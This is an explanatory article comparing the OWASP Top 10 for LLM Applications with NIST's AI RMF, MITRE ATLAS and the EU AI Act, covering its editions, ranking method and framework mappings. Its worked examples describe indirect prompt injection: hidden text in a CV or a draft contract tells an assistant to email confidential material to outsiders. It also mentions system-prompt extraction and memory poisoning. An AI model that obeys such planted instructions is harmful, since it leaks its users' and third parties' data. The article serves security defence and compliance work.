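# Steve Wilson's OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and its relation to NIST, MITRE ATLAS and AI regulation

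## The OWASP list and the three things it is compared with

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications lists the ten security risks that its contributors consider most serious in software built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Steve Wilson, a software executive, started the list in 2023, and it has gone through three editions since. Volunteers write it, and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes it. OWASP describes itself as a nonprofit foundation that works to improve software security through open-source projects, and everything it publishes is free. People who manage AI risk often compare the list with three other documents: the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the European Union's AI Act.

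Each entry in the list names a risk, defines it, describes how an attack might happen and recommends ways to prevent it. Wilson and his group wrote the list for developers who are putting a language model inside a product and connecting it to company data, not for ordinary users of ChatGPT.

### From a weekend draft to three editions

In spring 2023 Wilson was chief product officer at Contrast Security, an application-security company. By his own account in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of the handbook he published with O'Reilly the following year, he had found plenty of research on AI security in general but very little organised work on LLMs. So he collected the papers and blog posts he could find and summarised them with ChatGPT. Then he gave it a few entries from OWASP's existing Top 10 for web applications and asked for an LLM list in the same format. He sent the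 result to Jeff Williams, Contrast's chief technology officer, who had written the first OWASP Top 10 in 2001. Williams was encouraging, though Wilson had not mentioned that ChatGPT generated most of the list.

Wilson produced this first version, numbered 0.1, alone over one weekend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. OWASP approved the project that May. Wilson then led a core team of 15, with over 100 active contributors and a wider community of more than 400. By version 0.5 they had over 45 proposed vulnerabilities, which they cut to ten. It is unclear how much of ChatGPT's draft survived, but the group did much more than polish it, since they chose from so many candidates.

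The first full edition came out in August 2023. The team ranked the entries by how sophisticated each vulnerability was and how relevant it was to the way people actually use LLMs. It did not count incidents at this stage. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect in the core group, told Infosecurity Magazine that prompt injection (input that makes a model act against its operator's intentions) came first because developers face it whatever model they choose. Insecure plugin design ranked lower because it affects only those who add plugins.

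OWASP released the second edition on 19 November 2024 and labelled it "2025". It expanded the denial-of-service entry to include runaway costs and added two entries. One covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the user's question. The other covers leaks of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Many developers had assumed these instructions would stay secret, but OWASP (2024) cited recent incidents that showed otherwise. Insecure plugin design and model theft no longer have their own entries.

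The third edition followed in August 2026. OWASP's resource page (2026) is dated 3 August, while Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, gives 4 August.

In March 2025 the list project became the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which publishes the list along with guidance on AI agents, deepfakes and corporate governance. OWASP (2025) gave the project "flagship" status at the same time, which requires a vote of the foundation's global board, and counted over 600 contributing experts and nearly 8,000 active members. The project passed 30,000 LinkedIn followers in 2026.

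Wilson's titles have changed over time, and some sources give outdated ones. He had moved to the security company Exabeam by September 2024, when it announced his book, and is now its chief AI and product officer. In 2025 he co-chaired the GenAI Security Project with Scott Clinton. OWASP (2026), in its release of 2 September, calls Clinton the chair and Wilson the founder of the Top 10 and a board member of the project. Wilson still worked on the list itself, and Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* names him and Rock Lambros as project leads for the new edition.

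Since November 2024 the project has also taken money from sponsors. The first eleven included HiddenLayer, Lakera, Palo Alto Networks and Snyk, all of which sell security products. Some sponsors also contribute to the text, which is normal for an industry guide, but it means that some of the people who help decide which risks matter also sell products to address them.

### The ten risks of the 2026 edition

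The 2026 edition is the first to define its scope explicitly. It covers the model as a component inside an application. The project has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, for models that act with some independence, using tools and carrying memory from one session to the next. The two lists overlap, most obviously on excessive agency.

The table below follows the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, a summary produced in partnership with the OWASP project. Some press accounts get the order wrong. For example, ReversingLabs, a software-security vendor, swaps sixth and seventh place, though its article is otherwise one of the more informative. The last two columns show where each risk, or its nearest predecessor, ranked in the earlier editions. The numbers change so much between editions that an entry number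 is ambiguous without its year. "LLM06" was excessive agency in the 2025 edition and is unbounded consumption in the 2026 one.

| 2026 | Risk | What it means | 2025 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input, typed by a user or hidden in content the model reads, makes the model act against its operator's intentions | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes confidential, regulated or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel | 2 | 6 |
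| 3 | Excessive agency | Developers give the application more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Attackers tamper with or replace third-party models, training data or add-on components | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the further training that shapes a model, and with it the model's behaviour | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | The application sets no proper limit on use, so attackers can knock out the service, run up its costs or copy the model | 10 | 4 |
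| 7 | Misinformation | The model produces false or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a person or an automated process | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract material that developers supplied only to the model, such as system prompts and tool descriptions | 7 | – |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical index behind document retrieval let attackers plant results or infer other customers' data | 8 | – |
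| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it | 5 | 2 |

Not all of these risks are attacks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines that risk by the damaging action that follows from a bad output, whatever caused the output. An assistant that can delete files when it only needs to read them has the flaw even if nobody attacks it. Misinformation can also occur without an attacker. This matters when matching the list against a catalogue that contains only attacker behaviour.

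### How the 2026 ranking works

Both earlier editions rested on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 the project kept the vote and, for the first time, checked it against records of past incidents. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the team gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers, programs that read each record and assign it to a category. Of the records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort. In the final ranking the vote counts for three-quarters and the incident data for one-quarter. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product, and they did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the judgement of people who attack and defend these systems professionally.

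Incident data helped move misinformation up two places, to seventh. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, while the incident record put it near the top, the widest gap in the list according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The edition's explanation is that model output now feeds directly into other software, so a wrong answer turns into a wrong action. Invicti, which sells application-security tools, gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, and an engineer then searches for it for three hours. Its blog suggests that seventh place is probably still too low.

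Both the vote and the incidents supported moving excessive agency from sixth to third. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, objected in the ReversingLabs article that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own faults, so restricting that agency could leave an organisation less secure. His objection is more to the remedy than to the ranking.

Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. The edition's explanation for the low count, as quoted by Coker, is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." This is plausible, but the incident data cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if injection did less damage than practitioners fear. Security teams also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet leaks still appear in the record.

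The better reason to rank prompt injection first is that a model receives its instructions and the material it is working on in one stream of text. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo compared this with SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs typed data as a command. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending commands and data separately. LLMs have no equivalent, so defences can make prompt injection less likely but can't rule it out. In 2023 Wilson thought careful developers could largely avoid it, but he now treats it as inevitable. Applications are also becoming more exposed. Attackers can hide instructions in images or audio, and an instruction saved in an application's long-term memory can affect every later session that reads from it.

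ReversingLabs reports that the three-to-one weighting settles every final place, but a plain weighted average of ranks would not obviously keep prompt injection on top. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, which averages to 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, where Invicti reports that vote and data fully agree, would score 2 if both ranked it second, putting it ahead. The formula presumably uses something finer than ranks, such as the margin in the vote. Either way, the ranking behind any mention of "the number one LLM risk" in a compliance document mainly reflects how worried experts are, with a modest correction for evidence.

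Because models will sometimes be fooled, the edition's main advice is that developers should limit what the surrounding system lets a model access and change, so that a successful attack does little harm.

### A process, a catalogue and a law

NIST, a US federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. No general law requires companies to follow it. It describes a process that an organisation can apply to any AI system, with four functions: Govern (set policy and decide who is responsible), Map (work out the context and what could go wrong), Measure (assess and track those risks) and Manage (decide which risks to act on, and act). It covers security alongside other concerns such as fairness and privacy. In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which applies the framework to models that generate text, images and other content.

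MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of ways people attack AI systems. It comes from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. ATLAS breaks attacks down into tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage) and techniques (how the attacker does it), and it also includes case studies and mitigations. It does not rank anything. Analysts normally use it to describe a particular attack step by step or to plan a test.

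Unlike the others, the EU AI Act is a regulation. The EU adopted it in 2024, and it binds companies directly in every member state, with fines for those that break it. The Act classifies AI systems largely by what people use them for. Its strictest technical duties, which include cybersecurity, apply to "high-risk" systems, meaning those in listed uses such as recruitment or in certain product categories.

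| | Author | Legal force | Intended user | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Volunteers under a nonprofit foundation | None | Developers and security teams | What is most likely to go wrong in an LLM application, and how can its builders prevent it? |
| NIST AI RMF | US federal agency | Voluntary | Organisations that build or use AI | How should an organisation find, assess and handle AI risks? |
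| MITRE ATLAS | Nonprofit research organisation | None | Threat analysts, testers and defenders | What do attackers do to AI systems, and by what steps? |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Binding | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | What must a company do before and after it puts an AI system on the market? |

For example, an employer might use a recruitment assistant that reads applicants' CVs and can send email. An applicant could hide white text in a CV that instructs the model to forward the other applications to an outside address. A developer using the OWASP list would recognise prompt injection and excessive agency, and would probably stop the assistant from emailing strangers. An analyst could use ATLAS to record the steps of the attack in terms that other analysts share. The AI RMF would have prompted the employer to decide beforehand who owns this risk and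 how to test for it. Under the AI Act, recruitment is a high-risk use, so the assistant's supplier has legal duties that cover accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight as well as security. Fixing the email permission would meet only a small part of those duties.

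## How the list is mapped to NIST and MITRE ATLAS

OWASP links its list to other frameworks through mappings, tables that pair an entry in one framework with related entries in another. A developer who finds a prompt injection flaw can use a mapping to look up the matching ATLAS technique or the relevant NIST guidance. Fixing the flaw does not necessarily satisfy the NIST guidance, nor does following that guidance guarantee a fix.

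### From loose references to Appendix A

The project first linked to MITRE's resources in an early governance checklist for managers, which did not pair each risk with a technique.

The 2025 edition puts references inside the entries, under the heading "Related Frameworks and Taxonomies". Some are quite vague. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* links to a specific ATLAS technique, AML.T0018 ("Backdoor ML Model"), but for NIST it links to the AI RMF as a whole, with the comment "Strategies for ensuring AI integrity". The AI RMF divides its four functions into categories and then into 72 subcategories, so readers have to work out for themselves which ones apply.

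The ATLAS reference is also narrower than the entry. AML.T0018 covers attackers tampering with a model, while ATLAS has a separate technique, AML.T0020, for poisoning training data. The 2026 entry is wider still. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, poisoning can now happen anywhere an application ingests, transforms, retrieves or reuses data. No single ATLAS technique would cover all of that.

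Appendix A of the 2026 edition collects the framework mappings for all ten risks. SC Media counts nine frameworks, while Cyber Security News names eight, leaving out the AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

| Framework in Appendix A | Publisher | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Ten risks of AI agents |
| GenAI Data Security 2026 | OWASP | 21 risks to the data that generative AI systems use |
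| AIVSS | OWASP | A method for scoring how severe an AI vulnerability is |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems |
| ATT&CK | MITRE | Tactics and techniques for attacking ordinary computer systems |
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | MITRE | Types of flaw in software and hardware |
| AI RMF | NIST | A process for managing AI risk |
| AI 600-1 | NIST | The AI RMF applied to generative AI |
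| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body | Security controls for AI systems |

SC Media correctly counts nine, none of which is a law, but it calls them all "external" when three are OWASP's own.

### The Crosswalk

The mapping to laws is in a separate resource, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), a dataset with software built around it. The version dated 1 September maps 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act. The documentation for an April version, OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, describes 41 vulnerabilities from three lists: the 2025 edition of the LLM list, the agentic list and the data security list. The later version has one more list and ten more vulnerabilities, which suggests that another top 10 was added, possibly the 2026 edition of the LLM list.

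The Crosswalk covers more than the AI security frameworks in Appendix A. By April it also included DORA (the EU's law on digital resilience in finance), the payment-card industry's security standard, the US government's scheme for authorising cloud services, and standards for industrial control systems. A bank or power company probably already has to follow one of these, so its staff can use the Crosswalk to start from rules they know.

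The two resources also have different authors. OWASP credits the edition containing Appendix A to hundreds of experts, but that doesn't show how many of them checked the appendix. Emmanuel Guilherme Junior created the Crosswalk and leads it. CyberRisk Alliance's *Emmanuel Guilherme Junior*, a speaker biography, describes him as a senior IT auditor at a multinational company, a founding member of the LLM list and the primary author of the data security list. He therefore led work on both the data security list and its mapping, which probably makes the mapping more faithful to what the entries mean but also makes an outside check more valuable.

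The Crosswalk reportedly treats a mapping as unreviewed until a named reviewer signs it. This is a good rule, but following it takes a lot of work. The April version mapped two lists of ten entries to 23 frameworks each and one list of 21 entries to 21 frameworks, which makes about 900 pairings of a risk with a framework. Many of these pairings must cite several controls. It's worth checking for the signature before relying on a pairing in an audit.

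They should also record the version. The April documentation lists 17 frameworks in one place, 20 in another and 23 in the detailed file list for the LLM entries. Some of the difference comes from what counts as a framework, but it also suggests the dataset was growing faster than its documentation. The risk numbering is more likely to cause mistakes, because the April version uses the 2025 numbers and Appendix A uses the 2026 ones. Respan warns that test suites and security questionnaires tied to the 2025 numbers now point to the wrong risks.

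Unlike a printed table, the software lets users select the frameworks their company follows and see which risks those frameworks leave uncovered. They can also export the result to compliance systems, look up 50 documented incidents by risk, or run automated attacks linked to particular entries. OWASP advertises that the coverage score takes 60 seconds. A score that quick can only reflect which frameworks the user says the company implements, so a company could score well with controls it has documented but mostly not put into practice. This is presumably why the tool also lets users upload test results.

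### A worked example: prompt injection

Suppose a law firm builds an assistant that reads contracts from outside parties, searches the firm's files and sends email. Someone on the other side of a deal hides text in a draft contract, instructing the assistant to find the firm's notes on negotiating strategy and email them to an outside address.

The OWASP entry, LLM01:2026, helps the developers recognise the flaw. According to Respan's summary, malicious input can arrive in a retrieved document, an image, an audio file, the output of another tool or the application's saved memory. The developers can use that list to mark every place where outside text reaches the model. They can then restrict what the assistant can do after it reads such text, for instance by requiring a lawyer to approve any email to a new address.

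The matching ATLAS technique is AML.T0051, "LLM Prompt Injection", which describes the same thing as the OWASP entry under the same name. *Prompt Injection*, a reference page that matches identifiers across several frameworks, places the technique under the tactic "Execution", the stage at which attackers get their own instructions to run. ATLAS also separates direct injection, which the attacker types, from indirect injection, which the model picks up from other content, as in the law firm's case.

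ATLAS adds the other steps of the attack. The attacker has to get a document to the assistant, make the model follow the instruction, and have it collect the notes and get them out of the firm. The first step is hard to block because a law firm can't refuse to receive contracts. The last is much easier to block because the firm controls its outgoing email. The shared identifier also helps people in different jobs recognise the same problem. Respan's product attaches both OWASP and ATLAS identifiers to each flaw it confirms, so a developer and a security analyst can each look it up in the catalogue they already use.

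CWE is useful to programmers who have to find the fault in the code. Its closest entry to prompt injection is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The title is slightly misleading because it implies there is a proper way to neutralise the input, which exists for SQL injection but not for language models. A programmer who follows the CWE mapping and only cleans the input will end up with a weaker defence than one who reads the OWASP entry and limits the assistant's permissions.

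The list maps less closely to NIST, whose AI RMF covers every kind of AI system and has no category for prompt injection. The nearest subcategory is Measure 2.7, under which an organisation evaluates and documents the security and resilience of its system. NIST AI 600-1 is more specific and treats prompt injection as part of a broader "information security" risk. Its suggested actions under Measure 2.7 include red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system to see which attacks succeed.

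The NIST categories give the law firm's managers work to do, but they wouldn't tell its developers how to stop the attack. Someone has to decide whether the assistant should be able to send email at all, keep a record of the red-team results, and make sure the tests are repeated when the supplier changes the model. These tasks often go wrong because nobody in particular is responsible for them. The mapping is only a suggestion, since NIST lets organisations pick the categories that suit their needs and resources.

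Appendix A leaves out AI 100-2 (NIST, 2025), the NIST document that most resembles the list. AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, intended to give the field a common language. It has its own identifier for prompt injection, NISTAML.018, so the list's prompt injection entry could be mapped to it almost exactly. OWASP may have preferred the AI RMF because more managers know it, but a security team would probably find AI 100-2 more useful.

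### Risks that need no attacker

ATLAS fits less well when nobody is attacking. Suppose the law firm's assistant only needs to read files, but the developers connect it through an account that can also delete them. A lawyer asks it to tidy up duplicates, and it deletes the only signed copy of an agreement. This is excessive agency, and it results entirely from the developers' choices.

ATLAS can describe an attacker who exploits those permissions, but it has no technique for accidents, which involve no adversary. CWE fits accidents better because it catalogues flaws rather than attacks. CWE-250, for example, covers software that runs with more privileges than it needs. Map 3.5 of the AI RMF, on defining and documenting human oversight, is also relevant.

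Misinformation is an even clearer case. If the assistant invents a termination clause and a lawyer relies on it, it causes harm that no one intended. ATLAS covers misinformation only when an attacker exploits it, for example by publishing malware under the name of a software package that models keep inventing. NIST AI 600-1 has a risk category for confident false output, which it calls "confabulation", and Measure 2.5 of the AI RMF deals with showing that a system is valid and reliable.

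ATLAS is the better guide for prompt injection, and NIST is the better guide for misinformation. A security team that planned all its tests from ATLAS would test the assistant thoroughly for prompt injection but might never check whether it makes up clauses. This gap matters more after the 2026 edition, whose incident data ranked misinformation near the top. A mapping table with every cell in a row filled can hide the problem unless it grades how close each match is.

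### Tests of the fit

In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) tested the relationship between the list and ATLAS. They used directed content analysis to sort 52 ATLAS case studies, with the ten OWASP entries as categories. They found "substantial but uneven alignment" and three kinds of gap.

Some OWASP categories are underrepresented in the ATLAS cases. Misinformation and excessive agency are the obvious candidates, for the reasons above.

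Other vulnerabilities depend on the type of data a system handles. ATLAS covers all AI, including image recognition and malware detection, while the OWASP list covers applications built on language models. An attack that fools a face-recognition camera fits in ATLAS but has no natural place in the OWASP list. The list's 2026 edition slightly narrows this gap by including instructions hidden in images and audio, but only where a language model reads them.

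The third gap is in how attackers prepare, which ATLAS covers by recording how they research a target and assemble their tools. The OWASP list leaves this out because it describes weaknesses in an application, and an attacker reading a company's technical blog has not yet touched the application. The gap seems harmless for developers, who can't do much about such preparation, but it matters more to analysts who want to spot an attack early.

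The study is a short paper in a conference track for early-stage research and, judging by its timing, probably used the 2025 edition. The ATLAS case studies are notable attacks and research demonstrations, not a representative sample of what goes wrong in AI systems. Good alignment means that the two projects' contributors have noticed similar problems, but it doesn't show that the individual pairings in Appendix A or the Crosswalk are correct. To check those, several people would need to map the same entries independently and compare their answers.

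The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), published by the networking company, compares how well existing schemes cover various dimensions of AI risk. On content safety, which concerns harmful material in a model's output, it marks ATLAS and OWASP "No", NIST's taxonomy of attacks "Partial" and Cisco's own framework "Yes".

Cisco is proposing a rival scheme and chose the dimensions, so a favourable result is no surprise. The "No" for OWASP is mostly fair, though, because the list is about security, and a chatbot that writes abusive messages when asked doesn't fit any of the ten entries well. Misinformation is the closest entry and arguably justifies a "Partial".

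Cisco complains more broadly that the field has no unified approach to securing AI. OWASP instead keeps the frameworks separate and publishes tables that map between them. A single framework would save companies from translating, but only if most of them adopted it, and until then Cisco's adds another framework to map.

### Links in one direction

OWASP mostly links to NIST and MITRE, rather than the other way around. The AI RMF was published a few months before the list, so it could not have cited it. NIST's AI 100-2 has its own taxonomy and numbering. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* names NIST standards and ATLAS as the basis of MITRE's method for choosing security controls for AI systems. MITRE thus connected ATLAS to NIST's standards without building on the OWASP list. Individual NIST or MITRE publications may still cite the list, but that would be a much weaker link than an entry-by-entry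 mapping.

OWASP's volunteers have to correct their tables whenever MITRE or NIST changes an entry. For example, the 2025 edition gives an outdated title for AML.T0018, which ATLAS has since renamed "Manipulate AI Model". A vendor who advertises a product as "mapped to NIST" through the OWASP list is also relying on OWASP's judgement of what matches, which NIST has not endorsed.

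## How governments have used the list, and what the EU AI Act requires

Government bodies in the United States and Britain have cited the OWASP list, mostly as background reading. No known law requires a company to follow it. The EU AI Act doesn't mention it, though some of the Act's technical requirements cover the same risks.

### Citations in the US and Britain

The earliest known citation of the list is in "AI, Cybersecurity and the Health Sector", a briefing published on 13 July 2023 by the Health Sector Cybersecurity Coordination Center (HC3), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the briefing referred to version 0.5, which OWASP (2023) had labelled "a draft list". Wilson's introduction to that version invited feedback ahead of version 1.0.

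The citation seems to have been a minor part of the briefing. The agenda from HC3 (2023) mainly covers criminals' use of AI, for instance to write phishing emails and malware, whereas the list is about weaknesses in software built on LLMs. The HIPAA Journal's *HC3 Shares Tips for Defending Against AI-Enhanced Cyberattacks*, which summarises the briefing's advice to healthcare organisations, includes the NIST AI RMF and MITRE ATLAS but not OWASP.

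The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, used the list as a baseline when it asked organisations about LLM weaknesses that could affect intelligence analysts. In a question reprinted by The Sociable, it asked whether they had found threats "not well characterized by prior taxonomies", and gave the OWASP list as the example of a prior taxonomy.

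IARPA's *Characterizing Large Language Model Biases, Threats and Vulnerabilities RFI* (2023), dated 31 July, is a request for information "for planning purposes only". It gave organisations three weeks to reply and did not invite funding proposals, so Infosecurity Magazine overstated it by calling it a research project.

Britain has made more use of the list. On 31 January 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a voluntary code for AI security, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from planning to decommissioning. Respondents to a 2024 consultation had wanted more help putting the code into practice. According to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, the department therefore commissioned a guide from John Sotiropoulos, by then a co-lead of the OWASP list.

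Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* includes the list among its references, alongside MITRE ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and guidance from Singapore. It defines prompt injection and excessive agency and counts both among the most common threats. It also names "Model Denial of Service", an entry in the 2023 edition that OWASP had since replaced with unbounded consumption. For "complete taxonomies", it refers readers to ATLAS, NIST and the separate OWASP AI Exchange rather than to the list, which leaves out most risks by design.

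The guide works through four scenarios, one of which is a chatbot that an organisation builds on another company's LLM, the kind of software the list covers. The guide's solutions are only examples, and organisations can meet the code in other ways. A company could therefore follow the code, which is optional, without using OWASP's work at all. The guide also has no method for checking whether an organisation has met the code.

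In OWASP's announcement (2025), Scott Clinton, then Wilson's fellow co-lead, called the inclusion of OWASP's material "a fantastic validation". The inclusion is weaker evidence than he suggested, because one of the list's own leaders wrote the guide. But officials from DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed every draft, so the government did at least accept the references.

DSIT also took the code to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223. NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of government slides, describes the guide as the intended companion to that standard. This gives the list a small place in formal standards work, but an organisation that adopts TS 104 223 has to meet the specification's provisions, not the ten OWASP entries.

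The most practical use in healthcare comes from outside government. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026) announced the council's guide for US healthcare organisations on 1 June. A two-page appendix to the guide maps the OWASP list to healthcare controls. Unlike the 2023 briefing, this is something a hospital's security team could use directly. But the council is an advisory body and can't make the mapping compulsory.

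Companies can still make the list binding on each other by contract. For example, a hospital could require a software supplier to test for all ten risks before being paid. A regulator or court might also treat the list as evidence of what a careful developer should have known, although that would be much weaker than a legal duty to follow it.

### What Article 15 requires

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, so they don't cover most of the software the OWASP list is about. They normally wouldn't apply to a shop's customer-service chatbot, for example. The shop's main duty under the Act would be to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine.

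Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their life. Suppliers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

Robustness here means coping with errors and faults, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other software. Backups and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve it. Suppliers of systems that keep learning after they go on sale must also limit feedback loops, in which biased output becomes input for later decisions.

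The cybersecurity duty is in Article 15(5). High-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, suppliers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training
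- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which would include attempts to extract private data from a model
- model flaws.

Prompt injection is missing from this list, probably because of when the law was drafted. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, over a year before ChatGPT came out, and the terms in 15(5) come from older research on machine learning. The general duty is still broad enough to cover prompt injection. In the earlier recruitment assistant example, the applicant who hides instructions in a CV is an outsider exploiting a vulnerability to alter the system's outputs.

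Injection by a legitimate user is less clear. Suppose an employee with a valid login manipulates the same assistant into revealing colleagues' salaries. It is debatable whether the employee is an "unauthorised third party", since they are allowed to use the system, but not in this way. The OWASP entry avoids this problem because it covers malicious input from anyone.

### What Article 14 requires

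Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

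The human oversight measures in Article 14 have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Suppliers can build them in or specify them for the customer to carry out. Their purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so Article 14 may not cover money an agent wastes, even if the loss is serious for its owner.

Article 14's requirement for human oversight overlaps with part of OWASP's advice on excessive agency. In its 2025 entry, OWASP recommends that an application that writes social media posts ask the user for approval before publishing, which is human oversight in the Act's sense. OWASP also recommends a control that works without human supervision, in which the systems receiving a model's requests check each one against a security policy, so the model never determines its own permissions.

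An agent can act faster than a person can intervene. The recruitment assistant could have a well-trained overseer and a stop button, and still email every application to an outsider before anyone reacts. Removing its permission to email outsiders would prevent this. Neither Article 14 nor Article 15 explicitly requires suppliers to minimize permissions. Article 9, on risk management, probably comes closer, because it requires them to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible.

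### When these duties start

Articles 14 and 15 do not apply yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices.

The EU postponed both dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first deadline.

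| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated Article 113 reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot applies from that date.

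### Comparing the articles with the 2026 list

OWASP's Crosswalk, the open dataset of mappings, has a file that links the 2025 edition to individual articles of the Act. A companion file links each entry in OWASP's separate list for AI agents to Article 14. The ratings below come from comparing the 2026 edition with the wording of Articles 14 and 15 alone, and are not OWASP's.

| 2026 risk | Counterpart | Nearest duty | What the duty leaves out |
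|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Clear | 15(5), attempts to alter outputs; adversarial inputs | Possibly injection by authorised users |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Partial | 15(5), confidentiality attacks | Accidental leaks |
| 3. Excessive agency | Partial | 14, override and interruption | An explicit duty to minimise permissions |
| 4. Supply chain | Partial | 15(5), poisoned pre-trained components | Tampering with ordinary software packages, except under the general duty |
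| 5. Data and model poisoning | Clear | 15(5), which names both | Possibly data that the model looks up after training |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Partial | 15(5), attempts to alter performance | Runaway costs |
| 7. Misinformation | Clear | 15(1) and 15(3), accuracy; 14, automation bias | A way to measure accuracy in free text |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Partial | 15(5), confidentiality attacks | Exposure without an attack |
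| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Partial | 15(5), confidentiality attacks | Explicit mention of planted search results |
| 10. Improper output handling | None specific | Only the general duty in 15(5) | Checks on output before other software runs it |

Misinformation fits the Act much better than it fits MITRE ATLAS, because the Act's accuracy duty applies whether or not anyone attacks the system. The duty is still hard to apply to language models. A supplier can easily report how often a system correctly sorts CVs into two piles, but there is no equally obvious figure for a system that writes a paragraph about each candidate, where one invented sentence could lose someone a job.

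Improper output handling has the weakest match because the fault is in the software that receives the model's output. If a recruitment system runs text from its model as a database command, the programmers have made an ordinary security mistake. The general cybersecurity duty would probably cover that mistake, but the programmers wouldn't learn about it from Article 15(5).

Even where an OWASP entry has a clear counterpart in Article 15, following OWASP's advice may not satisfy the article. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of security for a particular system, and the supplier must be able to demonstrate it. The list gives general advice on prevention but no standard for deciding whether a system is secure enough. It also doesn't cover some of the Act's duties. For instance, public authorities, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness, must assess the effects on fundamental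 rights before they use a high-risk system.

The Crosswalk's links to the Act also need checking against the current law. The April 2026 documentation advertises a compliance checklist for August 2026, a deadline that has since moved for high-risk systems. It also describes one file as aligned with Articles 14, 15 and 52. The chatbot transparency duty was Article 52 in the Commission's draft but is Article 50 in the final Act, so the reference is probably left over from the draft.

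### Why a harmonised standard counts and the list does not

"Appropriate" is a vague word to design a product around, so EU product law relies on technical standards for the detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard that covers particular legal requirements. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are doing most of this work for the AI Act. Once a standard is finished, the Commission can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect under the Act.

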